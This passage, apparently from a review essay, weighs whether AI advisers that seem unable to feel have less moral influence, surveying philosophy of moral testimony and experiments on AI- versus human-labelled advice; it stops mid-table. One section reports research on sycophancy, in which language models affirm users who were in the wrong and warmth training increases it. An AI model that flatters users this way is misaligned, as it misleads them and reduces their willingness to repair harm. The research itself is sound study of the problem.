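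A colour-blind person who identifies colours with an instrument is in a similar position. He may never have seen red as other people see it, so there is something about red he doesn't know, but an electrician could still rely on him to say which wire is red.

The comparison is too favourable to the psychopath in one respect. Once someone has matched the instrument's readings to colour names by asking people with normal vision, it works on any new object, because a new red wire reflects light much as the old ones did. Moral problems are less uniform. If people rely on feeling to notice what matters in a situation that no rule covers, the psychopath will sometimes miss it and have no way of knowing that he has. Stipulating that he always gives correct advice hides this problem. An LLM resembles the instrument in that it learned from text by people who have feelings, and people can check its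 advice to see whether that is enough to make it accurate in unfamiliar cases.

Most people would hesitate to consult a psychopath even if they were told that his advice is always correct. They may worry that he could choose to mislead them and would care little about the harm. That worry is about his motives, so it does not apply to a machine that people think has no wishes of its own.

In real cases of emotional impairment, people also tend to have trouble with acting rather than advising. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described people who, after brain damage, still knew how they ought to behave but did not behave that way. An adviser only has to say what the listener should do, and the motivation to do it has to come from the listener.

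### What a bare verdict leaves out

Philosophers call it moral testimony when one person tells another that something is right or wrong. In Fletcher's example, a tourist on the way to a boxing match asks a friend where the stadium is and goes where she says, which is perfectly normal. If she then says that watching boxing is wrong, and the tourist returns to the hotel solely because she said so, something seems amiss.

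Fletcher confines the puzzle to cases in which the speaker gives a verdict without reasons and the listener has no other basis for accepting it. Many everyday examples don't meet these conditions. Suppose someone asks their mother whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin, and she advises against it until the friend's life is in order. The listener can easily guess that she thinks the money would let the friend put off facing the addiction, and can judge whether that is a good reason. A chatbot's advice about the laptop usually includes reasons, so problems with bare verdicts apply to only part of what it offers.

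*Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (Routley, 2024) summarises an influential explanation, by the philosopher Alison Hills, of what is wrong with moral deference. For Hills, understanding why an act is wrong means being able to explain why it is wrong, follow someone else's explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. People acquire these abilities through practice, not by being told the answer. Hills thinks that without such understanding people cannot reliably do the right thing, justify themselves to others or be fully virtuous. A seller who keeps the promise only because a chatbot said to would be no better prepared for the next promise.

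Fletcher accepts that this is part of the explanation but thinks it misses how strange the deferring person's state of mind is. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, and few people care enough about their moral understanding for that to explain why they seldom defer. "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" is odd in the same way, although judging a painting doesn't involve moral virtue.

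His own explanation is that moral feelings are at least difficult to form on someone's bare word. People feel anger or resentment in response to particular features of an act, and they experience the feeling as deserved by the act. They also have limited control over such feelings. If a reliable friend says only that Colin is admirable, a listener may well believe it, but will not feel admiration without knowing what Colin has done. Or someone who has thought carefully about the death penalty and found it acceptable might decide it is wrong purely because another person says so. Their earlier feelings will probably remain and clash with the new belief.

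Fletcher's account is one of the better philosophical reasons for thinking that feeling limits moral influence, but it concerns the listener's feelings rather than the speaker's. Even if the tourist's friend is passionately opposed to boxing, her bare verdict gives the tourist nothing to be indignant about. The same would be true if a chatbot said it. Either could give the tourist something to be indignant about by describing a boxer's brain injuries. Fletcher's account predicts that bare moral verdicts will have shallow effects whoever delivers them, and it gives no reason to expect a chatbot's to be shallower.

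Some philosophers think the problem with moral testimony is exaggerated. Sliwa, in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that an extremely reliable informant can make it reasonable to approve of something. This is compatible with Fletcher's psychological point, since a person can have good reason to admire Colin and still fail to admire him. But if Sliwa and Wodak are right, an adviser's reliability is what matters, and an unfeeling adviser could in principle be very reliable.

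### Deferring to an adviser and being convinced by it

The problems with bare verdicts arise when people defer to an adviser, but not when its reasons convince them. In an example from Landes and colleagues, a friend points out that an expensive mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on the buyer's flat, paved commute. The buyer can see that this is right even if the friend knows nothing about bikes.

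An adviser's capacity to feel could matter a good deal to someone who defers to the adviser. The seller who keeps the promise because a chatbot advised it is relying on the chatbot's moral judgment. If the seller thinks moral judgment requires feeling, the chatbot's perceived lack of feeling is a reason to give its advice less weight. Whether that is a good reason depends on whether sentimentalism is correct and on how accurate the chatbot's advice has proved to be.

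When people respond to reasons, their own feelings matter, not the speaker's, because a good argument is good no matter who makes it. Even the psychopath could move the seller by mentioning that the uncle has turned down another laptop.

Landes and colleagues think deference to LLMs is especially inappropriate because the systems produce statistically likely language without concern for truth. They think this does not matter when users assess the reasons for themselves. That seems slightly too generous, since reasons often include factual claims the user cannot check. The seller probably knows whether the uncle turned down another laptop, but someone weighing the ethics of a medical treatment may have to take the chatbot's word for how often it works. An adviser also chooses which reasons to mention, so a user who assesses each one correctly can still be misled by omissions. So even users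 who think for themselves rely partly on the adviser's accuracy and balance, which do not obviously require feeling.

An unfeeling adviser could also lose influence for a less rational reason. People who dislike or distrust an adviser may not bother to consider its arguments, even if the arguments are good.

### The dispassionate observer

The idea that emotion spoils moral judgment also has a long history. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements are about how an "ideal observer" would react. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six characteristics Firth gave this observer. It knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine and use all those facts at once, favours nobody, is dispassionate, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being.

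Even this observer may have some feeling. Firth wrote that it reacts "in a certain way", and the philosopher Richard Brandt took the reaction to include a feeling of approval. Critics have still objected that the theory neglects the role of emotion in morality.

Unlike a detached adviser, the impartial spectator in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) has feelings. Smith thought people should judge their conduct by imagining how it would look to someone with no stake in it. This spectator imagines himself in the situation of everyone involved, and approves of what a person does when he can share the feelings behind it. In the laptop case, he would understand the wish for another $100 and the uncle's disappointment, and would not favour either person because of who they were.

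Smith's spectator shows that an adviser can be impartial without being unfeeling. A program that feels nothing could still be partial, for example by consistently recommending whatever its owner prefers. Someone who values a chatbot for its lack of emotion may really want impartiality, which lack of emotion does not guarantee.

Giubilini and Savulescu took Firth's observer as the model for software they call an artificial moral advisor. A user would tell it which values matter, and it would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fitted those values. It might find a restaurant that serves only humanely raised meat, or identify which bin to use for a cup. The advisor's recommendations are conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", whereas Firth's observer has a single correct reaction. The designers would add basic limits, such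 as a ban on advice to kill or steal.

Giubilini and Savulescu respond to the complaint that software lacks emotions by arguing that emotions do two jobs in moral life. They quickly stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and they draw attention to morally important features of a situation. Giubilini and Savulescu believe software could eventually do both jobs with less bias. Disgust, for example, may alert someone to antisocial behaviour, but it also leads some people to condemn homosexuality.

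Emotions may have two further roles: approving of a moral conclusion, if Hume was right about what approval is, and motivating people to act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that their advisor could not replace human approval. For motivation, they suggest devices that would warn users when their physical state might distort their behaviour, since low blood sugar, for instance, is associated with aggression. In effect, the software would handle facts and consistency, while the user would approve and act. The software could still recommend compassion, or anger at an injustice, without feeling either.

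This is a plausible answer to the claim that a moral adviser must feel, but it does not describe today's chatbots very well. The proposed adviser applies values that the user has stated. An LLM usually answers the seller without asking about the seller's values, and the moral assumptions in its answer come largely from its training. It also lacks the complete knowledge of Firth's ideal observer. Being dispassionate is one of that observer's six characteristics, and on its own it does little to make a judge reliable.

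In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal misunderstands its users by assuming they have a fairly stable set of values to enter. They cite evidence that people work out their moral preferences partly in response to the situation they are in, and that a striking event, such as seeing a video of George Floyd's murder, can change those preferences quickly. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful, whereas the designers of a moral adviser would treat it as an error to correct.

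Deciding whether to accept a dispassionate adviser's recommendation is itself a moral judgment, open to the same biases that the advice was meant to remove. Liu and colleagues expect people to follow recommendations they already agree with and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the software learned from these reactions, it might gradually tell each user only what that user wanted to hear. Liu and colleagues' prediction seems too strong as a general rule, given how many people switched sides in Tamura and colleagues' experiment. But it identifies a real limit on how much influence an adviser gains from being neutral, because people can reject even perfectly fair advice when it conflicts with what they already believe.

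Liu and colleagues also note that the software, unlike a wise friend, has never acted in the world, so it cannot share moral experience or set an example. This matters because people learn some virtues by watching others practise them. It is a better case for calling detachment a defect than the claim that an unfeeling adviser cannot give correct answers. As with personal testimony, though, the disadvantage comes from a lack of experience rather than a lack of feelings.

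### An adviser without a motive

Lyu and colleagues present the psychological case for detachment as one of their two competing predictions. Moral principles are tied to people's core values, so an attempt to change those principles can feel like an attack. If people suspect the speaker of a hidden agenda, they become more defensive and pay less attention to what the speaker is saying. An LLM seems to have no agenda, so its listeners may feel less threatened and think harder about its arguments.

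The rival prediction is mainly about a perceived lack of independent intentions, which concerns agency rather than experience, so it could be true even if unfeeling advisers persuade less. Some users may also doubt that a chatbot is free of motives, since a company builds it and may profit from what it recommends. For example, a seller who asked an online marketplace's own chatbot whether to take the $300 offer would have good reason to be suspicious.

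The main evidence that people respond differently to an adviser without motives comes from consumer research. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared reactions to offers from AI and human agents. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a human. Garvey and colleagues give the example of an Uber passenger who finds that the price of the return trip has tripled. They explain that people suspect a human of greed in such a case, but see neither selfishness nor kindness in a machine.

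Because the machine lacked a motive, it escaped blame for bad offers but also missed out on credit for good ones. If moral advice works the same way, a chatbot that urges the seller to keep the promise will not seem self-interested, but it won't get the credit that a caring friend would for wanting things to go well with the uncle. Lacking a motive also helps only where people would suspect a human of having one. The person making an offer gains from a high price, while someone advising a stranger about a laptop usually gains nothing either way. A machine should therefore have its largest advantage over interested parties, such as the uncle himself or a political opponent, and little or none over a disinterested human.

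Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, provide evidence less favourable to machines on moral questions. They reasoned that people see artificial agents as having no goals of their own, and so think about how these agents do things rather than why. Across several studies with 1,668 participants in total, messages from artificial agents worked better when they were concrete than when they were abstract. In one study, described in Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020), people browsed a sunscreen website featuring either a human doctor or IBM's Watson, then said how likely they were to use sunscreen. The advice was either practical (apply sunscreen 30 minutes before going out) or about the purpose (healthy skin). Watson was more persuasive when it gave practical advice, but the type of advice made no difference when it came from the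 doctor.

Moral advice is largely about why someone should act a certain way. A chatbot might do well at telling the seller how to turn down the online buyer politely, but less well at explaining why a promise to an uncle matters. The perceived lack of goals that is supposed to make a machine more persuasive on moral questions would then make it less persuasive on the moral part of the conversation. But the result compares two kinds of message from a machine, and does not show whether the machine was more or less persuasive than the doctor overall. It also depended on how much people thought the agent could learn on its own, and in 2020 they did not normally expect machines to do this. People who have since had long conversations with LLMs may expect more of them.

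None of this research was about moral disagreement. Lyu and colleagues did study moral dilemmas, but they did not compare the LLM with a human adviser or measure what motives people attributed to it. They also suggested other reasons an LLM might be persuasive, such as its consistency and its ability to tailor examples to a listener's questions. Perceived neutrality is therefore only one possible explanation if an LLM changes people's moral views.

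### Whether the effects could cancel out

Suppose that seeming unable to feel lowers an adviser's influence by *f*, and seeming to have no motive raises it by *m*. A comparison of machine and human labels then measures roughly *m* − *f*, along with any other effects of the labels. The result is zero if *m* and *f* are both 5 points, but also if neither effect exists. Equal influence is therefore compatible with premise 4 but doesn't support it.

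The two effects could cancel exactly in one experiment, but it would be a coincidence if they did so everywhere, because their sizes should vary with the subject. Suspicion of motives is probably strongest in political disputes, while feeling probably matters most in intimate ones. If machines and people had equal influence across both kinds of topic, the simpler explanation would be that both effects are small.

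Researchers could also separate the effects by giving a human adviser something to gain. Participants might read the same advice to sell the laptop online from a chatbot, from a stranger with no stake, or from a stranger who earns a commission on the sale. Comparing the chatbot with only one of these strangers could miss either effect. If apparent neutrality increases the chatbot's influence, it should have more influence than the stranger on commission. If seeming unable to feel reduces its influence, it should have less influence than the stranger with no stake.

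Making a machine seem more human is unlikely to give it the benefits of feeling without the drawbacks. Garvey and colleagues found that people saw stronger intentions in more human-like machines and responded more favourably to their good offers. UTS, the Australian university where Kim worked, reports that human-like features or a human name also made AI more persuasive on questions of why. But these changes made people less willing to accept unfair offers, and led them to feel judged and disclose less. Reduced disclosure could matter for moral advice, since a seller who feels judged may not admit to having already messaged the other buyer.

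## Emotional language and expressed empathy from language models

If a chatbot describes the uncle clearing a space on his desk for the laptop, the seller may feel guilty without believing that the chatbot feels anything. Such descriptions could weaken the claim that an unfeeling adviser arouses less emotion, depending on how well LLMs write them and how much of the effect remains when readers know that a machine wrote them.

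### Moral and emotional wording

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compares arguments written by people with arguments written by Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. The arguments came from an Anthropic experiment in which participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument about it, without knowing who had written the argument. The 56 claims concerned policy questions, such as whether shops should sell lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments were about as persuasive as the human ones, and Carrasco-Farré examined whether they persuaded in the same way.

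Claude's arguments contained more moral language than the human arguments, with average scores of 12.09 and 9.91 in a count based on a dictionary of moral terms. "Suffering" and "dignity" were much more common in Claude's arguments, and "love" was more common in the human arguments. The average scores for emotional tone were almost identical, at 1.00 and 0.98.

However, the measure of tone adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so a passage full of both grief and joy can score the same as one with no emotion. The scores show that neither set of arguments was more cheerful, but they are little help in judging which would stir a reader more.

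The analysis also seems to have counted each argument three times, once for each reader. Four prompts for each of 56 claims would produce 224 arguments by Claude, but the sample contains 672. The overall difference in moral language would probably remain after correcting for this, but some smaller differences may not. The results do not show that moral language made Claude persuasive. Its arguments were also harder to read, so one feature may have offset the other, or neither may have mattered.

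More recently, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. They suggest that people like LLM replies because the models have learned a popular template and use it consistently. If so, writing a comforting reply depends partly on form, which a system can learn from text whether or not it feels anything. The template might lose its appeal for someone who sees it every day, which experiments with a single reply would not detect.

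### Moral Turing tests

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a computer's answers from a person's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapted this test to moral explanations. The researchers asked 68 philosophy students why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They then paired the best student answer on each act with the first answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and showed the pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning computers.

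Of the ten pairs of answers, participants agreed more with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they did with the student. They also tended to think that GPT-4's answers came from a more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous author. But they did not find either set of answers significantly more compassionate or emotional. These results do not refute the claim that people withhold moral trust from unfeeling advisers, because nearly everyone assumed that both authors were human and so presumably able to feel.

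Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify which one. About 80 percent were right more than half the time. When explaining their choices, 68 percent said at least once that the computer's answer seemed more rational or less emotional. They may have noticed a real difference that the earlier ratings were too crude to detect, or they may have seen less emotion in an answer because they now thought a computer had written it.

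*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply by other researchers, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style. This is plausible given the materials. GPT-4's answers were about 25 percent longer, and where a student wrote that a robber had "hurt an innocent man", GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". If style explains the preference, the experiment is poor evidence that GPT-4 reasons well about morality. It would still show that wording alone can make an unknown author seem more virtuous, which is the claim that the objection to premise 4 depends on.

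In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) examined whether people's agreement with an answer is related to who they think wrote it. The 153 judges read answers that people and two older OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family gave to 60 dilemmas, guessed who wrote each answer, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time for one model and 71 percent for the other.

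In emotionally difficult dilemmas such as the footbridge case, judges agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, by about half a standard deviation. But the agreement score combined the verdict with the reasons for it. The newer model, which accounted for most of this preference, was less willing than people to approve of the harmful act. Judges may have liked its verdict against pushing the man more than its explanation.

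Judges agreed less with answers they thought came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. The gap ranged from 0.31 standard deviations for impersonal moral dilemmas to 0.67 for questions with no moral content, where a capacity to feel should matter least. The cause is unclear. Believing that a machine wrote an answer may reduce agreement, but people may also assume that an answer they dislike came from a machine. To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign the authorship labels themselves, as they have done in studies of empathy.

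### Empathic messages with a human or AI label

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people think AI cannot feel or care, and that these abilities make social support effective. Emotional support is therefore a favourable test case for the argument about detachment. If a perceived lack of feeling reduces the effect of a machine's words anywhere, it should do so when they express sympathy.

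*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. In the basic design, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. They were told that either an AI or another participant had written it, though an LLM wrote all of them. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and those replies left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. In the first experiment, with 725 people, the difference in perceived empathy was 0.34 standard deviations.

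Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated that experiment with 272 people and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025). Average ratings of empathy were 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The AI label reduced perceived empathy, but people still found the model's replies highly empathic.

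The loss also depended on the kind of empathy expressed. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person's welfare. Zhao found no significant label effect on ratings of understanding, but clear effects on ratings of sharing and caring. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. These findings fit the general view of machines as fairly good at thinking and poor at feeling. A chatbot may therefore lose little by being a chatbot when it says it understands why the seller is torn, but more when it says it feels the seller's anguish.

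*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* gave about 1,050 people identical medical advice under different labels. The AI label reduced perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and perceived reliability by 0.28. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, though perceived lack of feeling may not explain all of the effect. Reliable medical advice does not require feelings, so part of the loss probably comes from a general distrust of machines. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone, even though a person who could feel had supposedly helped to write it.

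Labeling a story as written by AI can also reduce the empathy that readers feel for the person in it. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, participants read personal stories by people and by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT based its story on the participant's own experience, readers who were not told who wrote each story felt more empathy for ChatGPT's than for a human's, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among readers who were told, the difference was no longer significant. The label appears to have removed ChatGPT's advantage, though readers still felt about as much empathy for its invented story as for a real person's.

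In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. They gave each person a reply from a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

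In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025), observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than carefully selected human replies, including some by trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But these observers were judging replies to somebody else, and a person can judge a message compassionate without taking any comfort from it.

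People may also avoid empathy from AI when they have a choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck more often but rated the AI replies higher. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect who chose AI and when, since participants were free to pick the source they expected to like.

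A chatbot cannot change the mind of someone who never asks it for advice. If people take their most painful moral problems to friends because they want sympathy, perceived detachment could limit which moral questions chatbots influence, even if it does not make their advice less persuasive. Experiments that assign people an adviser do not measure this effect, because participants do not choose whom to ask.

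### From feeling heard to changing a view

These experiments measured how people felt about a message. Those feelings, like trust in an adviser, may not show whether the message changes a person's moral views.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with users too readily or flatter them. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed that person's behaviour or disapproved of it. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to do one or the other.

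Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
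| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large differences for a single reply or a short conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one. There was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval rather than the affirmation.

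Labeling identical replies as human or AI directly tests whether lower trust reduces influence. Participants rated the replies labeled as human higher for quality and trustworthiness. Moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity, was also about one point higher for these replies on a scale from 0 to 7. But the label did not significantly affect how much the replies changed participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

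Despite that result, the label may still have made some difference. Judging by the precision of the published estimates, the experiment could have missed a change of up to roughly half a point in the reply's effect. Participants were also imagining someone else's conflict, and the researchers did not vary the label in the live chats, where participants had more at stake.

### Warm words and affirming advice

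Cheng and colleagues also tested tone. According to a 2025 preprint of the same research, they had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the intimate, casual voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. Half of the participants in the first experiment read these versions, and the rest read neutral, machine-like ones.

The warm tone had no significant effect on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Affirmation changed people's moral view of their own conduct whether the prose was flat or friendly. Tone did slightly affect moral trust. In the preprint's analysis, a friendly tone made a disapproving adviser seem more moral but did little for an affirming one. That makes sense, since criticism gives people more reason to doubt the critic's intentions.

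Feelings may still have played a part. People enjoy hearing that they are right, so affirmation may have worked by making them feel better about themselves. That explanation fits premise 2 but weakens premise 4, since a machine-sounding reply that people believed came from a machine would have engaged their feelings enough to change their judgment.

Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An adviser may therefore affect moral emotions by what it leaves out, even if its tone stays calm. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for instance, used a chatbot that was told to stay neutral and calm.

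Cheng and colleagues also found some support for the rival view, that detachment helps an adviser persuade. In the experiment with labels, the reply had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants in the research often called the affirming AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only taking their side. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than varying it, so people may call an adviser objective because it has already convinced them.

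Warmth and affirmation are harder to separate outside experiments. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to sound friendlier also became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ordinary models already do this often. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

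A warm tone could therefore influence moral views in everyday use, even though it had no detectable effect when the researchers kept the advice the same. For example, a friendly chatbot may be more likely to tell a seller who hints at wanting the $300 that taking it is reasonable.

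## The same moral advice credited to a machine or a person

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but labelling the reply as human or AI made no clear difference to how much it changed their view of their own behaviour. Other researchers have used the same method with moral dilemmas to test whether the same advice is less persuasive when credited to an LLM than to a human. If it is, we would expect the laptop seller to give more weight to four sentences about keeping promises when they are credited to a philosopher than to ChatGPT.

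### Why the words have to stay the same

People often prefer an LLM's replies to a human's, and if the LLM's replies are better written, their quality could hide a distrust of machines. Randomly crediting identical text to a machine or a person removes this problem. Any difference in how people respond that is too large to be chance must then come from the label and what people infer from it.

Influence here means the distance between the answers that opposite pieces of advice produce:

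influence = average answer after altruistic advice − average answer after self-interested advice

Suppose that, on a scale from −50 to 50, people answer 30 after altruistic advice credited to a philosopher and 10 after self-interested advice credited to a philosopher. When the same texts are credited to ChatGPT, they answer 25 and 15. The average answer is 20 in both cases, but the philosopher's influence, measured as the difference between the two answers, is 20 points and ChatGPT's is 10.

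Such differences are hard to measure precisely. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error for the difference between the two influences is twice the margin for the average influence of the advice, so an experiment needs four times as many people to measure the effect of the label as precisely as the effect of the advice. A study that shows advice works can easily be too small to show that the label makes no difference.

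### Advice about the footbridge

Krügel and colleagues published an early comparison in 2023 and ran a second experiment with 1,269 people in May of that year. Both studies used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, soon after its release, about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The table shows how many participants then thought it was right to push a stranger off a bridge.

| Experiment | Named adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
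|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| First, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Second, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Second, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Second, without argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| Second, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

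The advice had a very large effect, and removing the argument did not detectably weaken it. Krügel and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT influenced people about as much as the moral advisor did. They based this on separate tests of people who read advice to push and people who read advice against it. In both groups, answers did not differ significantly by who was credited with the advice or whether it included an argument.

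However, separate tests can miss a small loss of influence in each direction, and the gap was smaller under ChatGPT's name in all three comparisons. Across the second experiment, the gap was about 58 points for the moral advisor and 48 or 49 for ChatGPT. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is about 0 to 19 points. The result is borderline, but it fits a small human advantage better than exact equality.

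The argument about detachment should also apply most strongly to the footbridge case, because the thought of pushing someone to his death is so upsetting. But ChatGPT's apparent lack of feeling is only one possible reason for the smaller gap. The phrase "moral advisor" suggests relevant expertise, while the other group read that ChatGPT was a chatbot that relies on deep learning "to talk like a human", which may have made its advice sound like imitation.

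### The laptop under two names

In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice about the laptop and five other everyday dilemmas. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote all the advice. People who read self-interested advice answered about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice (p = 0.001). This gap differed by only about 2 points between advice credited to ChatGPT and advice credited to the philosopher Frederick Shields (p = 0.70).

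Landes and colleagues describe the two advisers as equally persuasive, but the study was too small to establish that. The published statistics imply a confidence interval of about 11 points on either side of the 2-point difference. The advice itself had an effect of only about 13 points, so the data are consistent with equal influence, but also with either adviser having twice the influence of the other. To show that two advisers are practically equal, researchers would have to decide what difference is too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

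Among people who thought they were reading ChatGPT's advice, it had a detectable effect in three of the six dilemmas, and the evidence was strongest for the one about selling a laptop. That dilemma is therefore a good test of whether a label can reduce the advice's influence, because the advice had some influence there.

Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, at 57.6 out of 100 compared with 51.1. They also thought the philosopher more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but trusted the two about equally when it favoured self-interest. Perhaps praise of loyalty and gratitude seems more sincere from someone who could feel them, while the source matters less for a point about market prices. That would fit premise 4, the claim that people place less moral trust in an adviser who seems unable to feel. But the extra trust did not detectably increase the philosopher's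 influence.

### An adviser with a ridiculous record

Landes and colleagues next examined whether a bad reputation makes an LLM less persuasive. In their second study, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried a system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o following one of two sets of hidden instructions. Participants asked it two questions of their own and saw its advice on another dilemma.

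Half of the participants got sensible advice, and the rest got advice that sounded helpful but was useless. For example, when one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. After two such answers, people rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the sensible advice.

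Everyone then returned to the laptop or the car and read one of the passages from the first study, believing AdviceAI had just written it. Self-interested advice moved people about 18 points towards the self-interested option, whether AdviceAI had been sensible or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them the other way, by about 6 points after the sensible version and 11 after the absurd one.

This null result is more informative than the first study's. The sensible AdviceAI had a total influence of about 24 points, and the absurd one about 29. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 15, so a record of absurd advice probably reduced the adviser's influence by no more than a fifth. One reason may be that the last piece of advice improved people's opinion of the absurd version. By the end, they rated the quality of its advice at about zero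 instead of −33.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for selling to the highest bidder. One group read the usual advice about market value and future purchases. Another group read a bare recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it equally long. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

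The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the self-interested option, and the absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it. The sensible reasons did not work significantly better than no reasons. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to the recommendation itself if the advice passes a quick check for obvious faults. They call this rule of thumb "seems good enough".

The evidence that sensible reasons add nothing is weaker than the evidence that absurd ones backfire. The published averages imply that sensible reasons moved people about 10 points, or 3 more than the bare recommendation. A rough confidence interval for that difference runs from −1 to 7, so sensible reasons could have doubled the bare recommendation's effect. Participants had also already judged the dilemma once, and a seller who has thought about what another $100 could buy learns little from a chatbot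 that mentions it.

Even so, Krügel and colleagues found the same thing with a very different dilemma. If people mostly respond to the recommendation, they are deferring, and deference should depend more than any other kind of influence on what they think of the adviser. The lack of a clear label effect is therefore more surprising than it would be if people were weighing good arguments.

### More dilemmas, and two advisers at once

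The largest set of comparisons comes from *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg doctoral dissertation that reports four studies using advice written by ChatGPT. In the first two studies, Wolff, unlike Krügel and colleagues, included people who received no advice, which makes it possible to see which advice had an effect.

In the first study, 1,168 people, most of them students, judged dilemmas of varying difficulty after the advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human moral expert. The second study, with 754 people, used 20 everyday dilemmas from the same research scale as the laptop case. In that study, the advice labeled as human was presented as the majority opinion in a recent survey.

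Wolff reports the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means advice made no difference to the odds of a choice, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled them. The table compares each group with people who received no advice, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Advice | Choice measured | AI label | Human label |
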